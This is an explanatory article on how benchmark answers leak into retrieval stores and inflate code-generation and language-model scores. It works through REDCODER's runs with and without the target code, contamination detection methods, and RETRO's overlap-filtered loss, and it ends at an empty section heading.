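# Retrieval databases that contain the test answer: how they inflate code-generation scores and how to detect it

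## How an answer gets into a retrieval store and why it changes the score

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a search component adds documents to a language model's prompt before the model writes code. The documents come from a retrieval store, which is anything the system can search while it works, such as a database of functions, a project's own repository, a memory of past tasks, or the web. Programmers do something similar when they look up an existing function before writing a new one. *Retrieval Augmented Code Generation and Summarization* (Parvez, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) cites that habit as the inspiration for REDCODER, a system for Java and Python.

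Researchers test these systems on benchmarks, which are sets of programming problems that each come with a reference solution, called the target or gold answer. If the target is also in the retrieval store, the search component may find it and the model may copy it. The score then measures how well the system finds code, but readers take it to measure how well the system writes code. One way to measure the effect is to run the test twice, once with the target in the store (a target-present run) and once after deleting it (a target-absent run). If the benchmark is meant to measure code writing, the inflation is the target-present score minus the target-absent score.

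### From query to code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. One of them asks for a function that takes a list of integers and adds up the odd numbers in even positions. The answer is one line of Python. Codex, the OpenAI model introduced in the same paper, got it right on about 17% of attempts.

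In a retrieval system, the text of that problem becomes the query. The system's builders have already made an index of the store, a data structure that lets a search run without reading every document, so everything they put in the store is searchable before the test begins. A retriever then ranks the documents by how well they match the query, usually by one of two methods.

BM25 is a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

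Dense retrieval uses neural networks to turn the query and each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The retriever then ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's, often measured by the dot product.

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, illustrate the difference between keyword search and dense retrieval with a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. A keyword search has trouble finding a passage that calls Sauron a "villain", but a dense retriever can match the two. A dense retriever can therefore also find a leaked solution whose description is worded differently from the test problem. If the store holds the test problem's exact wording next to its solution, a keyword method such as BM25 is enough to find it.

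Only the top k documents go any further. Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CODERAG-BENCH*, put the five highest-ranked documents in front of the problem. Parvez and colleagues tried values of k up to 10 for code generation and wrote the combined input as

x′ = x ⊕ Y₁ ⊕ Y₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Yₖ

where x is the description of the wanted function, each Y is a retrieved piece of code, and ⊕ means joining end to end. They cut the result off at 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), the most their model could read. So a target can sit in the store and still never reach the model, because it ranked too low or fell past the cut.

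The last component is the generator, the language model that reads the combined input and writes the code. If a retrieved document contains the line that sums the odd numbers, the generator only has to identify that line and copy it.

The simplest pipeline searches once and writes one answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, describes a shift towards systems that alternate between searching and writing, including autonomous agents that decide when to search again. An agent that can rephrase its query after a failed search has more chances to find the test answer than a system that searches once.

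### Scoring the output

Exact match is one of four measures that recur in this literature. It is the percentage of outputs identical to the reference code, so a correct answer counts as a miss if even one variable has a different name.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many short runs of consecutive tokens the output shares with the reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short. It therefore gives partial credit for overlap, sometimes to code that doesn't work. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) show a function that should return the mean of an array but is useless because it returns the wrong variable. It still scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU.

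Their alternative, CodeBLEU, is a weighted sum of four parts: BLEU; a version of BLEU that gives the language's keywords five times the weight of other tokens; the share of the reference's syntax tree that the output reproduces; and the share of the reference's data-flow links, which show where each variable gets its value, that the output reproduces. In one worked example, the four parts are 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67, which gives a CodeBLEU of 69.73 with equal weights.

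Pass@1 ignores the reference text and runs the code. It is the percentage of problems for which a single generated solution passes the tests. Chen and colleagues define the general form, pass@k, as the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it with less noise they generate n attempts for each problem (200 in their case), count the number r that pass, and average this quantity over the problems:

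1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For k = 1, the expression reduces to r/n, the share of attempts that pass.

A system that copies the target exactly gets full marks on exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU, and it also passes the tests if the reference solution is correct. Without the target, a system often scores close to zero on exact match, because a correct program seldom matches someone else's character for character, but it can still pass the tests. The same leak can therefore raise exact match much more than pass@1.

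### Four routes into the store

Sometimes the store and the test set come from the same crawl. For example, REDCODER's code database came from CodeSearchNet, a large collection of functions from open-source projects on GitHub, and one of its main test sets was a filtered selection from the same collection. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because a researcher who wants both the store and the test set to be large and realistic will often use the same source for both. Parvez and colleagues knew of the overlap, excluded the targets by default, and also reported results with them included.

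Someone can also index the solutions on purpose. For CodeRAG-Bench, Wang, Asai and colleagues made a document from each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of basic Python exercises, by joining the problem's text to its solution. These documents served as gold context, the material that annotators mark as the right thing to retrieve, so the gold context in both sets includes the answer. For DS-1000, a set of data-science problems in the same benchmark, the gold context is documentation for the library functions that the solution uses, which helps a programmer without giving the solution. Chen and colleagues had written HumanEval's problems by hand because GitHub was already full of solutions to existing problems, but the CodeRAG-Bench documents make HumanEval's solutions available for retrieval.

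Many benchmarks take a real repository, remove a function or go back to an old bug, and ask the system to write the code that the project's developers wrote. If the index was built from a version of the project after that work was finished, the store may contain that code. Deleting the target function alone does not solve this, as *SpecAgent* (2025) points out, because the tests and calling code that developers wrote after the function existed remain and reveal a good deal about it. The paper calls this "future context leakage". *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by building its index from the base commit, the state of the project before the change in question.

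The open web is also a retrieval store, and it hosts many of the benchmarks themselves. In 2021 Chen and colleagues counted more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site whose problems went into the APPS benchmark. They worried that models would train on those pages, but an agent with a browser can open them directly. The fullest recent measurements concern medical questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of exposure: search results that point to a benchmark's own pages, a page with the question's text or its source but no answer, and a page with both question and answer. Only the third fully counts as having a target in the store. It occurred on nearly a quarter of the items in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions.

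### How large the inflation is

A little arithmetic connects all of these cases. Let h be the fraction of test items for which the retriever finds the target and puts it in the prompt. On those items the system succeeds with probability c. Once someone has removed the target and rerun the test, it succeeds on the same items with probability b. Suppose the remaining items score s in both runs. Then:

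target-present score = hc + (1 − h)s

target-absent score = hb + (1 − h)s

inflation = h(c − b)

Suppose the system retrieves the test answer for 90% of problems (h = 0.9). It solves 95% of those problems with the answer (c = 0.95) and would solve 40% of them without it (b = 0.40). Retrieving the answers then inflates the score by h(c − b) = 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, or 49.5 percentage points. If the system also solves 40% of the remaining problems, it scores 89.5% on the benchmark, compared with 40% without the answers.

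The formula is a simplification. One problem's solution may be a useful example for another problem, so removing the solutions can also change s. And b is seldom the model's score without retrieval, because removing the target moves the next document up in the ranking, and that document may help.

In CodeRAG-Bench, BM25 ranked the right solution first for every HumanEval problem, so h was effectively 1 whenever the solutions were in the store. On the web, h can be far lower; for MedMCQA it was a quarter. The medical agents answered correctly more than 95% of the time once they had retrieved the answer, so c was above 0.95.

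The MedMCQA figures show why it is hard to estimate b, the rate at which an agent would have answered the exposed questions correctly anyway. In that study, h is 0.24 and c is 0.95. The main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 72.47% on the whole set with web search switched off. Using that score for b gives an inflation of about 5 points, but switching off search removes legitimate sources along with the leaked answers. On questions where search turned up no benchmark-related pages, the agent scored 90.24%. Using that score instead gives an inflation of about 1 point, but those questions may be easier. Measuring b requires rerunning the same questions with the answers blocked and the rest of the web left open.

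The formula also explains why weaker models tend to gain more. Copying a solution takes much less skill than devising one, so c is often similar for weak and strong models, while b is lower for weak ones. When Wang, Asai and colleagues gave models the HumanEval solutions directly, StarCoder2-7B, a small open model, rose from 31.7% to 94.5%, while GPT-4o rose from 75.6% to 92.6%. GPT-4o went from leading by 44 points to trailing by 2, which is arguably worse than the inflation itself for anyone who uses the benchmark to choose a model. There are exceptions, because c can also vary. Command-R, a model optimised for retrieval, rose only from 43.3% to 51.2% with the solution in its prompt.

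The gain from retrieval also depends on b in plain-text question answering. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that three recent models answered 31 to 78% of the questions in existing benchmarks without any documents, and that supplying the correct passage added 18 to 54 points. On newly generated questions, which the models mostly could not answer from memory, the correct passage added 42 to 76 points. So a model that has memorised a benchmark will show little inflation from retrieval, however many answers the store contains, because memorisation rather than coding ability has already raised its b.

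### Answers in the store and answers in the weights

Training contamination raises scores much as a leaked store does. The model saw the test answers during training and holds them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have studied this problem for longer than they have studied leaked stores. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) counts a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues among the first to draw attention to it, and notes that the field still has no single definition. In practice, the two problems differ in what an investigator can do about them.

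Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for test items. Earlier researchers found 108 problems from APPS in the training data of StarCoder-7B this way. The model's pass@1 on those problems was 4.9 times its score on the others. Most commercial developers do not disclose their data, and *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a comparison "practically impossible" for their models. Researchers can only infer contamination in those models from how they behave.

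Dates provide one kind of evidence. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, studied GPT models on Codeforces and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Pass rates correlated with how often a problem appeared on GitHub and when it was released relative to the model's training cutoff. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) similarly compares two batches of contest problems, one from before January 2025 and one from after. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ends in that month, showed almost no sign of leakage on the later batch, while Gemini 3 Flash showed some on both.

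Zhao and colleagues try to determine which individual benchmark problems a model has seen. They train a stand-in model on half of a sample of problems, train a classifier to recognize those problems from the stand-in's output, and then apply the classifier to the suspect model. Researchers had already confirmed by other means that the model had seen 108 APPS problems, and the classifier caught over 65% of them. This is a clear advance on an earlier detector with an accuracy of 40 to 50%, but it still misses up to a third of the confirmed cases.

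An investigator can search a retrieval store for the test answer, delete any document that contains it, rebuild the index and run the same model on the same problems again. Any change in the score beyond ordinary run-to-run variation comes from the deletion. The equivalent test for training contamination would require retraining the model from scratch without the suspect data. If the model retrieves from the web, the investigator can only block parts of it. A search for the answer's exact text will also miss near-duplicates, which give away the same solution in another form. Even after the deletion, the score may still be contaminated, because the model may have been trained on the deleted document.

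### When finding the target is the task

Finding the target is the correct result in code search, where a retriever has to pick the function that matches a description from a large pool. CodeRAG-Bench includes such a task, built on the Python part of CodeSearchNet, with 22,177 queries and a pool of 22,177 functions. The targets have to stay in that pool because the queries would otherwise have no correct match.

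Code search measures evaluate only the ranking of results, not any code a model writes afterwards. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries of one divided by the position of the correct result, so a correct function in second place earns 0.5. REDCODER's retriever scored about 0.69 on this measure in both Java and Python. CodeRAG-Bench uses NDCG@10, which also rewards a correct result for appearing near the top and gives no credit below tenth place. A high value on either measure means the retriever ranks correct results near the top. If the same retriever then feeds a generator in a code-writing test, and the targets are still in the store, a high value also means that h is large.

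Search benchmarks can also leak, when the answer appears in the query. *Agent Retrieval Bench* tests whether coding agents can find the relevant parts of a repository, using 345 examples drawn from real development work. If a query contained the path of the correct file or the text of the final patch, plain string matching would solve it. *Agent Retrieval Bench* therefore checks the queries for exact paths, patches and the identifiers of the fixing commits, but leaves the correct files in the store because the agent is supposed to find them there.

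## REDCODER: the same system tested with and without the target code

Parvez and colleagues tested REDCODER with and without the target code in its retrieval database. On one of their three test sets, removing the target code eliminated more than 90% of the gain from retrieval.

### The retriever, the generator and the store

REDCODER's retriever, SCODE-R, consists of two neural networks, one that turns descriptions into embeddings and one that does the same for code. Both start from a model that already knows something about code, such as GraphCodeBERT. Parvez and colleagues then trained them on descriptions and the functions that belong to them. For each description q, its own function p⁺ competes with the other functions pᵢ⁻ in the same training batch, and the training minimises

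L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(sim(q, pᵢ⁻)) ) ]

where sim is the dot product of two embeddings. L is close to zero when the description's own function scores far above the rest. So the training teaches SCODE-R to take a description and find the function that someone wrote for it. If the test targets are in the store, that is the same thing as finding the answers.

SCODE-R extends the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, who had also trained theirs against "hard negatives", passages that score highly under BM25 but don't contain the answer. Parvez and colleagues left these out because, they argue, a function that resembles the target can still help the generator. SCODE-R is therefore not trained to rank such functions low, and it can still rank them highly once the target itself is removed.

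The generator is PLBART, a model pre-trained to restore corrupted code and text. Plain REDCODER gives PLBART the description and the retrieved functions. REDCODER-EXT also gives it each retrieved function's own description, if there is one.

Two of the three test sets come from CodeXGLUE, a suite of code benchmarks. Parvez and colleagues reversed its code-summarisation task, using each summary as the request and the matching function as the target. The resulting sets have 10,955 Java and 14,918 Python test items, with requests averaging 12 to 14 words and functions averaging just under 100. The third set, Concode, has 2,000 Java test items. Its functions average only 27 words, but its requests are longer because they also list the variables and methods of the surrounding class.

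For CodeXGLUE, the store was a deduplicated copy of CodeSearchNet with 1.6 million Java functions and 1.2 million Python functions. Concode has a different format, so its store was Concode itself. That store held 104,000 functions, which is the combined size of Concode's training, validation and test sets.

### Exact match in the two conditions

The table gives exact match, in per cent, for each system that Parvez and colleagues tested in both conditions. PLBART on its own uses no retrieval database, so it has only one score per test set.

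| Test set | Targets | PLBART alone | Top retrieved function, unchanged | REDCODER | REDCODER-EXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE Java | removed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.95 | 10.21 |
| CodeXGLUE Java | kept | – | 21.0 | 29.4 | 37.0 |
| CodeXGLUE Python | removed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.88 | 9.61 |
| CodeXGLUE Python | kept | – | 19.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 |
| Concode | removed | 18.6 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| Concode | kept | – | 61.7 | 67.5 | 76.2 |

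The effect is largest on Concode. PLBART alone scores 18.6, and REDCODER-EXT scores 76.2 with the targets in its store, so retrieval seems to add 57.6 points. Without the targets, REDCODER-EXT scores 23.3, which is 4.7 points above PLBART. The other 52.9 points, about 92% of the apparent gain, depended on having the answer in the store. On CodeXGLUE, that share is about 72% for both languages.

With the target code left in the database, a program that returns the top-ranked function unchanged scores 61.7 on Concode, about three times the 20.1 of the best model without retrieval in the same comparison. In their introduction, Parvez and colleagues highlight the rise from 18.6 to 23.4 with the targets removed, and they don't present the 61.7 as an achievement.

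SCODE-R finds the target less often on CodeXGLUE. Its mean reciprocal rank of about 0.69 comes from a search over CodeXGLUE's validation and test sets, and with the full store of over a million functions it puts the target first for only about a fifth of requests. The inflation is larger than that, though. For REDCODER-EXT on Java it is 26.8 points, and since inflation equals h(c − b) and c − b cannot exceed 1, the target must have reached the generator on at least 26.8% of items. SCODE-R ranked it first on 21.0%. On the other items, PLBART must have picked the target out from further down the list. (This assumes that removing the targets left the scores on all other items unchanged.)

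The descriptions in REDCODER-EXT probably explain how. When the target is in the store, its description is presumably identical or nearly identical to the test request, so the generator only has to find the function whose description matches. The scores fit this explanation. With the targets removed, adding descriptions raises exact match by 1.3 points on CodeXGLUE Java and lowers it by 0.1 on Concode. With the targets kept, adding them raises exact match by 7.6 and 8.7 points respectively. A developer who tests only with the targets present can therefore mistake a feature that barely helps for a clear improvement, as well as overestimate the system's score.

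BLEU and CodeBLEU, which give partial credit, rise less than exact match. On CodeXGLUE Java, keeping the target code in the retrieval database raises REDCODER-EXT's BLEU by 13.8 points and its CodeBLEU by 14.1, about half the increase in exact match. On Concode, the increases are 39.2 and 38.3 points.

Parvez and colleagues ran the same comparison on the reverse task, describing a given function. For Python, keeping the target descriptions in the database raised REDCODER's BLEU from 21.0 to 47.0. Returning the top retrieved description unchanged scored 46.6, so the generator added 0.4 points when the answers were available.

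### What remained after the targets were gone

The target-absent scores on CodeXGLUE are harder to interpret. PLBART alone doesn't reproduce a single Java or Python function there, which is unsurprising because it has to generate about a hundred words of someone else's code from a dozen words of description. Yet REDCODER-EXT, with the targets removed, exactly reproduces 10.21% of the Java functions (roughly 1,120) and 9.61% of the Python functions (roughly 1,430). The descriptions alone were not enough to write these functions, so the missing details very likely came from the retrieved code.

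Neither the *REDCODER* paper nor its appendix gives the matching rule Parvez and colleagues used to decide what to delete from the store. They could have deleted only the target's own record, every function with identical text, or anything sufficiently similar, and how much of the target remained depends on which they did. The front page of their code release lists the stores, the trained retrievers and some sample search results, but it doesn't give the rule either.

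When SCODE-R's top result is used as the answer, exact match is 0.00 in both languages, and even one match among the 10,955 Java items would have produced 0.01. BM25 also scores 0.00, so neither retriever ever ranked an exact copy of the target first. Either deleting all text identical to a target or deleting one record per target from an already deduplicated database would produce this result. Neither method would remove a function that differs from the target by a single name.

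The appendix has an example of what such a filter leaves behind. The task is to write a function for a Java video library that gets the "MuxerStream" at a given position. The target is a five-line function that calls the library's native code, checks whether the result is empty, and wraps it in a new object. SCODE-R's first result is a function from the same library that does the same for a "Muxer". Its third result does the same for a "DemuxerStream", with the same argument and error declarations as the target. PLBART alone writes something plausible but quite different, with a BLEU of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. REDCODER-EXT takes the third result and changes the class names, and its output as printed is identical to the target. The appendix gives this output a BLEU of 0.81, but identical text would score 1, so there may be a misprint.

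Whether this third result counts as a near-duplicate is debatable. It returns a different kind of object and calls a different native function, so it wouldn't pass the target's tests. But it reveals all of the target code except a few names, and the request supplies the most important one. Variable names in the code suggest that this whole group of functions was generated by SWIG, a tool that produces this kind of connecting code automatically. If so, the database may contain dozens of similar functions.

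This is one example, and Parvez and colleagues didn't count how many there are, so the extent of the problem can only be inferred. Several results support the same inference. One is that PLBART scores only 0.10 in Java and 0.03 in Python on CodeXGLUE with BM25's results, against 8.95 and 8.88 with SCODE-R's results from the same store. Extra code in the prompt is evidently not enough, and the generator needs the particular functions that SCODE-R finds.

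*CodeT5+* (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2023) provides a more telling result. It introduced a family of code models and tested one on REDCODER's released store. The model can both retrieve and generate code. Without retrieval, it scores 0.00 on exact match, and so does the top function it retrieves. When the model is given that one function along with the request, it scores 11.66 in Java and 11.83 in Python. It has no second example to combine with the first, so on more than one item in ten, a single function that was not the target contained enough for the model to edit it into an exact match.

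Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building A Coding Assistant via the Retrieval-Augmented Language Model*, directly examined how retrieved code relates to correct output. Their system, CONAN, uses the same test sets and stores built the same way. They split the test items by whether CONAN reproduced the target exactly, and measured how similar the top retrieved function was to the target. The similarity was about twice as high for the items CONAN reproduced exactly. (A later sentence in the paper reverses the two groups, apparently by mistake.) Short functions could account for part of this difference, since they are easier to match and easier to write.

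They also kept CONAN's generator and swapped its retriever, which gives cleaner evidence. On CodeXGLUE Java, the three retrievers returned code with a BLEU of 21.3, 26.0 and 28.1 against the target, and the generator's output scored 29.0, 33.6 and 37.7 respectively. The output score rose with the retrieval score and was 7.6 to 9.6 points higher each time.

The remaining gain is still legitimate. A programmer who adds a function to a video library can also look at the neighbouring functions, and a tool that adapts them correctly is useful. But a 10% exact match on CodeXGLUE is mostly evidence that REDCODER can adapt closely similar functions, and is not a reason to expect the same gain in a project that has none. Measuring how much of the gain depends on near-duplicates would require finding them in the store, removing them and rerunning the test.

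### Why Concode is a special case

Concode replaces many of the names in its functions with generic ones: a method becomes "function", its arguments become "arg0" and "arg1", and quoted text becomes "concode_string". Parvez and colleagues suspect that this is why PLBART alone scores 18.6 on Concode and 0 on CodeXGLUE, since it no longer has to guess the names a programmer chose. The generic names also make unrelated functions look more alike, and BM25's results overlap much more with the targets on Concode than on CodeXGLUE.

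Concode was known to contain many duplicates before anyone built a retrieval system on it. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) searched ten datasets for near-duplicates and found by far the most in Concode, where he counted 68.7% of the methods as duplicates. A random split of 60% for training and 40% for testing would leave 77.8% of the test methods with a near-duplicate in the training set.

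These percentages don't carry over directly to REDCODER. Allamanis examined about 229,000 methods and ignored any with fewer than 20 names and literal values, which would exclude many of the short functions in the benchmark. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also explain in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* that Concode is split by repository rather than at random, so the test functions come from different projects than the training functions. Splitting by project usually reduces this duplication. In another Java dataset, Allamanis found that it reduced the share of test files with a near-duplicate in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%.

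REDCODER may have lost some of that protection. Its Concode store is large enough to hold the test set as well as the training set, and the targets have to be in it for the target-present run. If Parvez and colleagues removed only the current request's target for the other run, the remaining 1,999 test functions were still there, including any from the same project. They don't say whether they removed only that target or the whole test set. The small gain of 4.7 points suggests that any test functions left in the store made little difference to the final score. However, PLBART alone, which scores 18.6, may already get many of the easy, repetitive functions right that a near-duplicate would otherwise have helped with.

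### Keeping targets out of the training examples

Researchers also need to keep the target functions out of the generator's input during training. They train the generator by taking a description, retrieving some functions, and adjusting the model to make the correct function y more probable given the combined input x′. If x′ already contains y, copying is the quickest way to make y highly probable, so the model may learn little from the description except which of the retrieved functions to copy.

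This would happen constantly without a filter. CodeXGLUE's 164,923 Java training functions come from CodeSearchNet, as does the store, and SCODE-R is trained to find them. A generator trained on such examples would do very well in a target-present test. In a target-absent test, it would still copy the top result, which would now be the wrong function. Its score could fall below that of a model without retrieval, which would make retrieval look useless and the inflation look larger than it would be for a properly trained generator.

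Wang and colleagues describe a filter for this in the appendix of the CodeT5+ paper. For every training example, they retrieve the k most similar functions and make sure the text of the target doesn't appear in any of them. Since the filter compares exact text, a copy with one changed name would get through. A generator trained on many such examples can learn to copy a function and adjust the names, which is what REDCODER-EXT did with the video library.

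Parvez and colleagues exclude the target code by default, presumably during training as well, because otherwise their target-absent scores would be hard to explain. They don't say whether they trained a separate generator for the target-present run, with the targets visible during training. If they did, the 52.9 points on Concode combine the effect of having the answers in the database with the effect of training the generator with them visible. The number still shows how far a careless setup can inflate a score, but it is less suitable as an estimate of the effect of adding the answers to a finished system's database.

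### Later systems and the limits of matching text

Later researchers also removed the target code from the retrieval database. In this setting, CodeT5+ scored above REDCODER-EXT with just one retrieved function, and with five it reached 13.02 in Java and 12.93 in Python. CONAN reached 17.2 in Java and 14.6 in Python. Li and colleagues write that they removed the targets "to prevent information leakage", reasoning that programmers rarely find the exact function they need in a real search. They attribute the zeros for retrieval alone in their table to this removal.

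The REDCODER paper describes the Concode store as the training and validation sets combined, which would make 102,000 functions, but its table lists 104,000, the size of the training, validation and test sets together. Retrieval alone scored zero, which indicates that the targets were not in the store either way, though other test functions may have been.

Yang and colleagues retrieved only from the training set, so no test function was ever in the store. This setup makes it unnecessary to remove the targets, provided that the training set holds no copies of them, but near-duplicates can still affect the score. The three models they tested gained most noticeably on HearthStone, a set of Python classes for the cards in a computer game, where retrieval raised exact match by an average of 41.6%. The code for each card has much the same structure, so a retrieved card serves as a template. The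 test set has only 66 cards, so each one shifts the score by 1.5 points.

REDCODER, CodeT5+ and CONAN were all scored on CodeXGLUE and Concode by comparing text, without running the code. This favours retrieval even when the retrieved code is wrong. On CodeXGLUE Java with the targets removed, SCODE-R's top result scores 26.68 on CodeBLEU, although it is a different function from the one requested. PLBART, which generates an attempt at the requested function, scores 14.96. Parvez and colleagues attribute the retriever's high score to its results being real code.

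Seven doctoral students in computer science rated 30 pairs of Python functions, one written by REDCODER and one retrieved. On a scale of 1 to 5, REDCODER's functions scored 3.10 for whether they would compile and 2.06 for similarity to the target, while the retrieved functions scored 3.16 and 2.09. Real programmers had written the retrieved functions, so their 3.16 for compiling reflects the difficulty of judging an isolated function by eye more than the quality of the code. The 30 pairs were deliberately chosen from cases where REDCODER had the lower BLEU score.

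The metrics also sometimes move in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved functions from one to five, CodeT5+'s exact match in Java rose from 11.66 to 13.02, while its BLEU fell from 33.83 to 32.42. For HumanEval, they ran the programs against tests instead of using these metrics.

Li and colleagues evaluated CONAN both by exact match and by whether the generated programs passed tests. They used CONAN to draft code from the retrieved functions and passed the draft to DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. On CodeXGLUE Java, this raised the model's exact match from 0 to 21.4. On the test-based benchmarks, its score rose from 75.0 to 77.4 on HumanEval, a difference of about four problems, and from 68.9 to 69.9 on MBPP. A second model, CodeQwen1.5, gained 22.5 points of exact match and 1.4 points on HumanEval, and lost a point on MBPP.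 The choice of metric only partly explains the larger gains on CodeXGLUE, because a store of GitHub functions is less likely to contain code that closely resembles HumanEval's hand-written problems. The models could also solve most of those problems without retrieval, whereas on CodeXGLUE they started from zero and could not predict the names the original programmer had chosen.

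## RETRO: measuring the benefit of retrieval at each degree of text overlap

REDCODER's two runs compare only a store that contains the target with one that doesn't. A store may also contain half of a test document, one copied paragraph or only a common phrase, and deleting exact copies leaves these partial matches in place. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) measured how much of each piece of test text was already in the store, then compared models with and without retrieval at each degree of overlap.

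The measure was developed for RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), a DeepMind language model that can search MassiveText, a store of 1.75 trillion tokens from web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and GitHub code. Most of the results in this line of research concern prediction loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing document. None of them shows whether model-written code would pass tests.

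RETRO processes a document in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches the store for passages with similar embeddings, called neighbours, and uses them to predict the next chunk. Each neighbour comes with its continuation, the 64 tokens that followed it in its source. If the store holds a copy of the test document, RETRO retrieves the text it has just read, and the continuation is the text it has to predict next. In an experiment with a small version of RETRO on C4, a collection of web pages, the continuations alone provided 56% of the benefit of retrieval and the neighbours alone provided 22%.

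### The overlap score and the filtered loss

To score a test chunk of m tokens, Borgeaud and colleagues retrieve its 10 nearest neighbours from the store, each up to 128 tokens long with its continuation. They then find s, the length of the longest unbroken run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of them. The overlap is

r = s / m

which runs from 0, when the chunk shares no token with its neighbours, to 1, when one of them contains the whole chunk.

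They measure loss in bits per byte. If a model gives a chunk the probability p, the chunk costs −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts every token with near certainty pays almost nothing. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. The filtered score uses only the chunks whose overlap is at most some limit α:

bpb(α) = (total bits for chunks with r ≤ α) / (total bytes in chunks with r ≤ α)

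At α = 1, this is the ordinary score on the whole test set. At α = 0.125, it covers only chunks that share at most 8 consecutive tokens out of 64 with their neighbours.

Here is an invented example with ten chunks of equal length. Six have an overlap of at most 0.125, and on these a model without retrieval scores 0.90 bits per byte and a model with retrieval scores 0.85. Two chunks have an overlap of 0.5, with scores of 0.85 and 0.60. The store contains the last two in full, and the scores on these are 0.80 and 0.10.

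| Limit α | Chunks included | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

Retrieval improves the ordinary score by 0.22. At low α, which gives a better estimate for text that is new to the store, the gain is only 0.05. The slope shows how much each model benefits from overlap. Between α = 0.125 and α = 1, the loss falls by 0.20 with retrieval but by only 0.03 without it.

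The model without retrieval can have a slope too, because it may have memorised the same text during training and because copied text tends to be formulaic and easy to predict. Comparing the two slopes therefore helps to separate the effect of the store from training contamination, which deleting a document from the store cannot do.

This method also takes less work than deleting targets, since it doesn't require rebuilding an index or running the model again. The disadvantage is that each value of α covers a different set of test chunks, and some sets are easier than others, so the reliable comparison is between two models at the same α.

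The score r can miss overlap, because a longer match may exist outside the 10 neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues also compute r from the neighbours of the test chunk itself, whereas RETRO predicts that chunk using the neighbours of the chunk before it. A high r therefore means that the text is in the database, but not necessarily that RETRO received it.

### What happened on Wikitext103

Borgeaud and colleagues' results on Wikitext103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, show why they needed such a measure. They trained a model on the benchmark's training articles, added RETRO's retrieval components, and tested it with several retrieval databases without retraining it. The scores are perplexities, another way of expressing prediction loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

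| Retrieval store | Tokens in store | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| MassiveText, 1% | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| MassiveText, 10% | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| MassiveText, all | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

The last figure, 3.92, is far below the best earlier result in the comparison, 10.81, from a model called Megatron. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute it partly to overlap that their deduplication missed. They had removed Wikitext103's validation and test articles from their Wikipedia data, and had also removed any document that was at least 80% similar to a test document, based on the 13-token runs the two shared.

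One of their examples suggests how copies got through the filter. Two web pages retrieved from C4 reproduce the opening of a test article about the actor Daniel Radcliffe almost word for word, with small changes such as the spacing around brackets or "movie" in place of "film". The filter compared whole documents, so a web page that copies an article's introduction and then continues with other material could easily fall below the 80% threshold.

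The table also shows that a store's size matters less than its contents. The 1% sample of MassiveText is more than four times as large as the Wikipedia store but helps less. C4 and the 10% sample are almost the same size, yet perplexity is 10.23 with C4 and 14.95 with the sample. A larger store contains more useful background but is also more likely to contain a copy of the test text, so a graph of score against store size mixes the two effects. On C4's own test set, enlarging the store from 900 billion tokens to its full size raised the largest model's gain from 0.07 to 0.12 bits per byte.

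Borgeaud and colleagues also tested RETRO on 23 Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised in September 2021, after the store was complete. Retrieval reduced the 7.5-billion-parameter model's loss on these articles from 0.65 to 0.61 bits per byte, or about 6%. On Wikitext103, it reduced the same model's perplexity from 10.65 to 2.22, or about 66% fewer bits per token. Both sets come from Wikipedia, so much of the difference between the two gains is probably due to copies in the store. Some of it is legitimate, because a store also contains less background on recent events than on old ones.

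### The filtered curves

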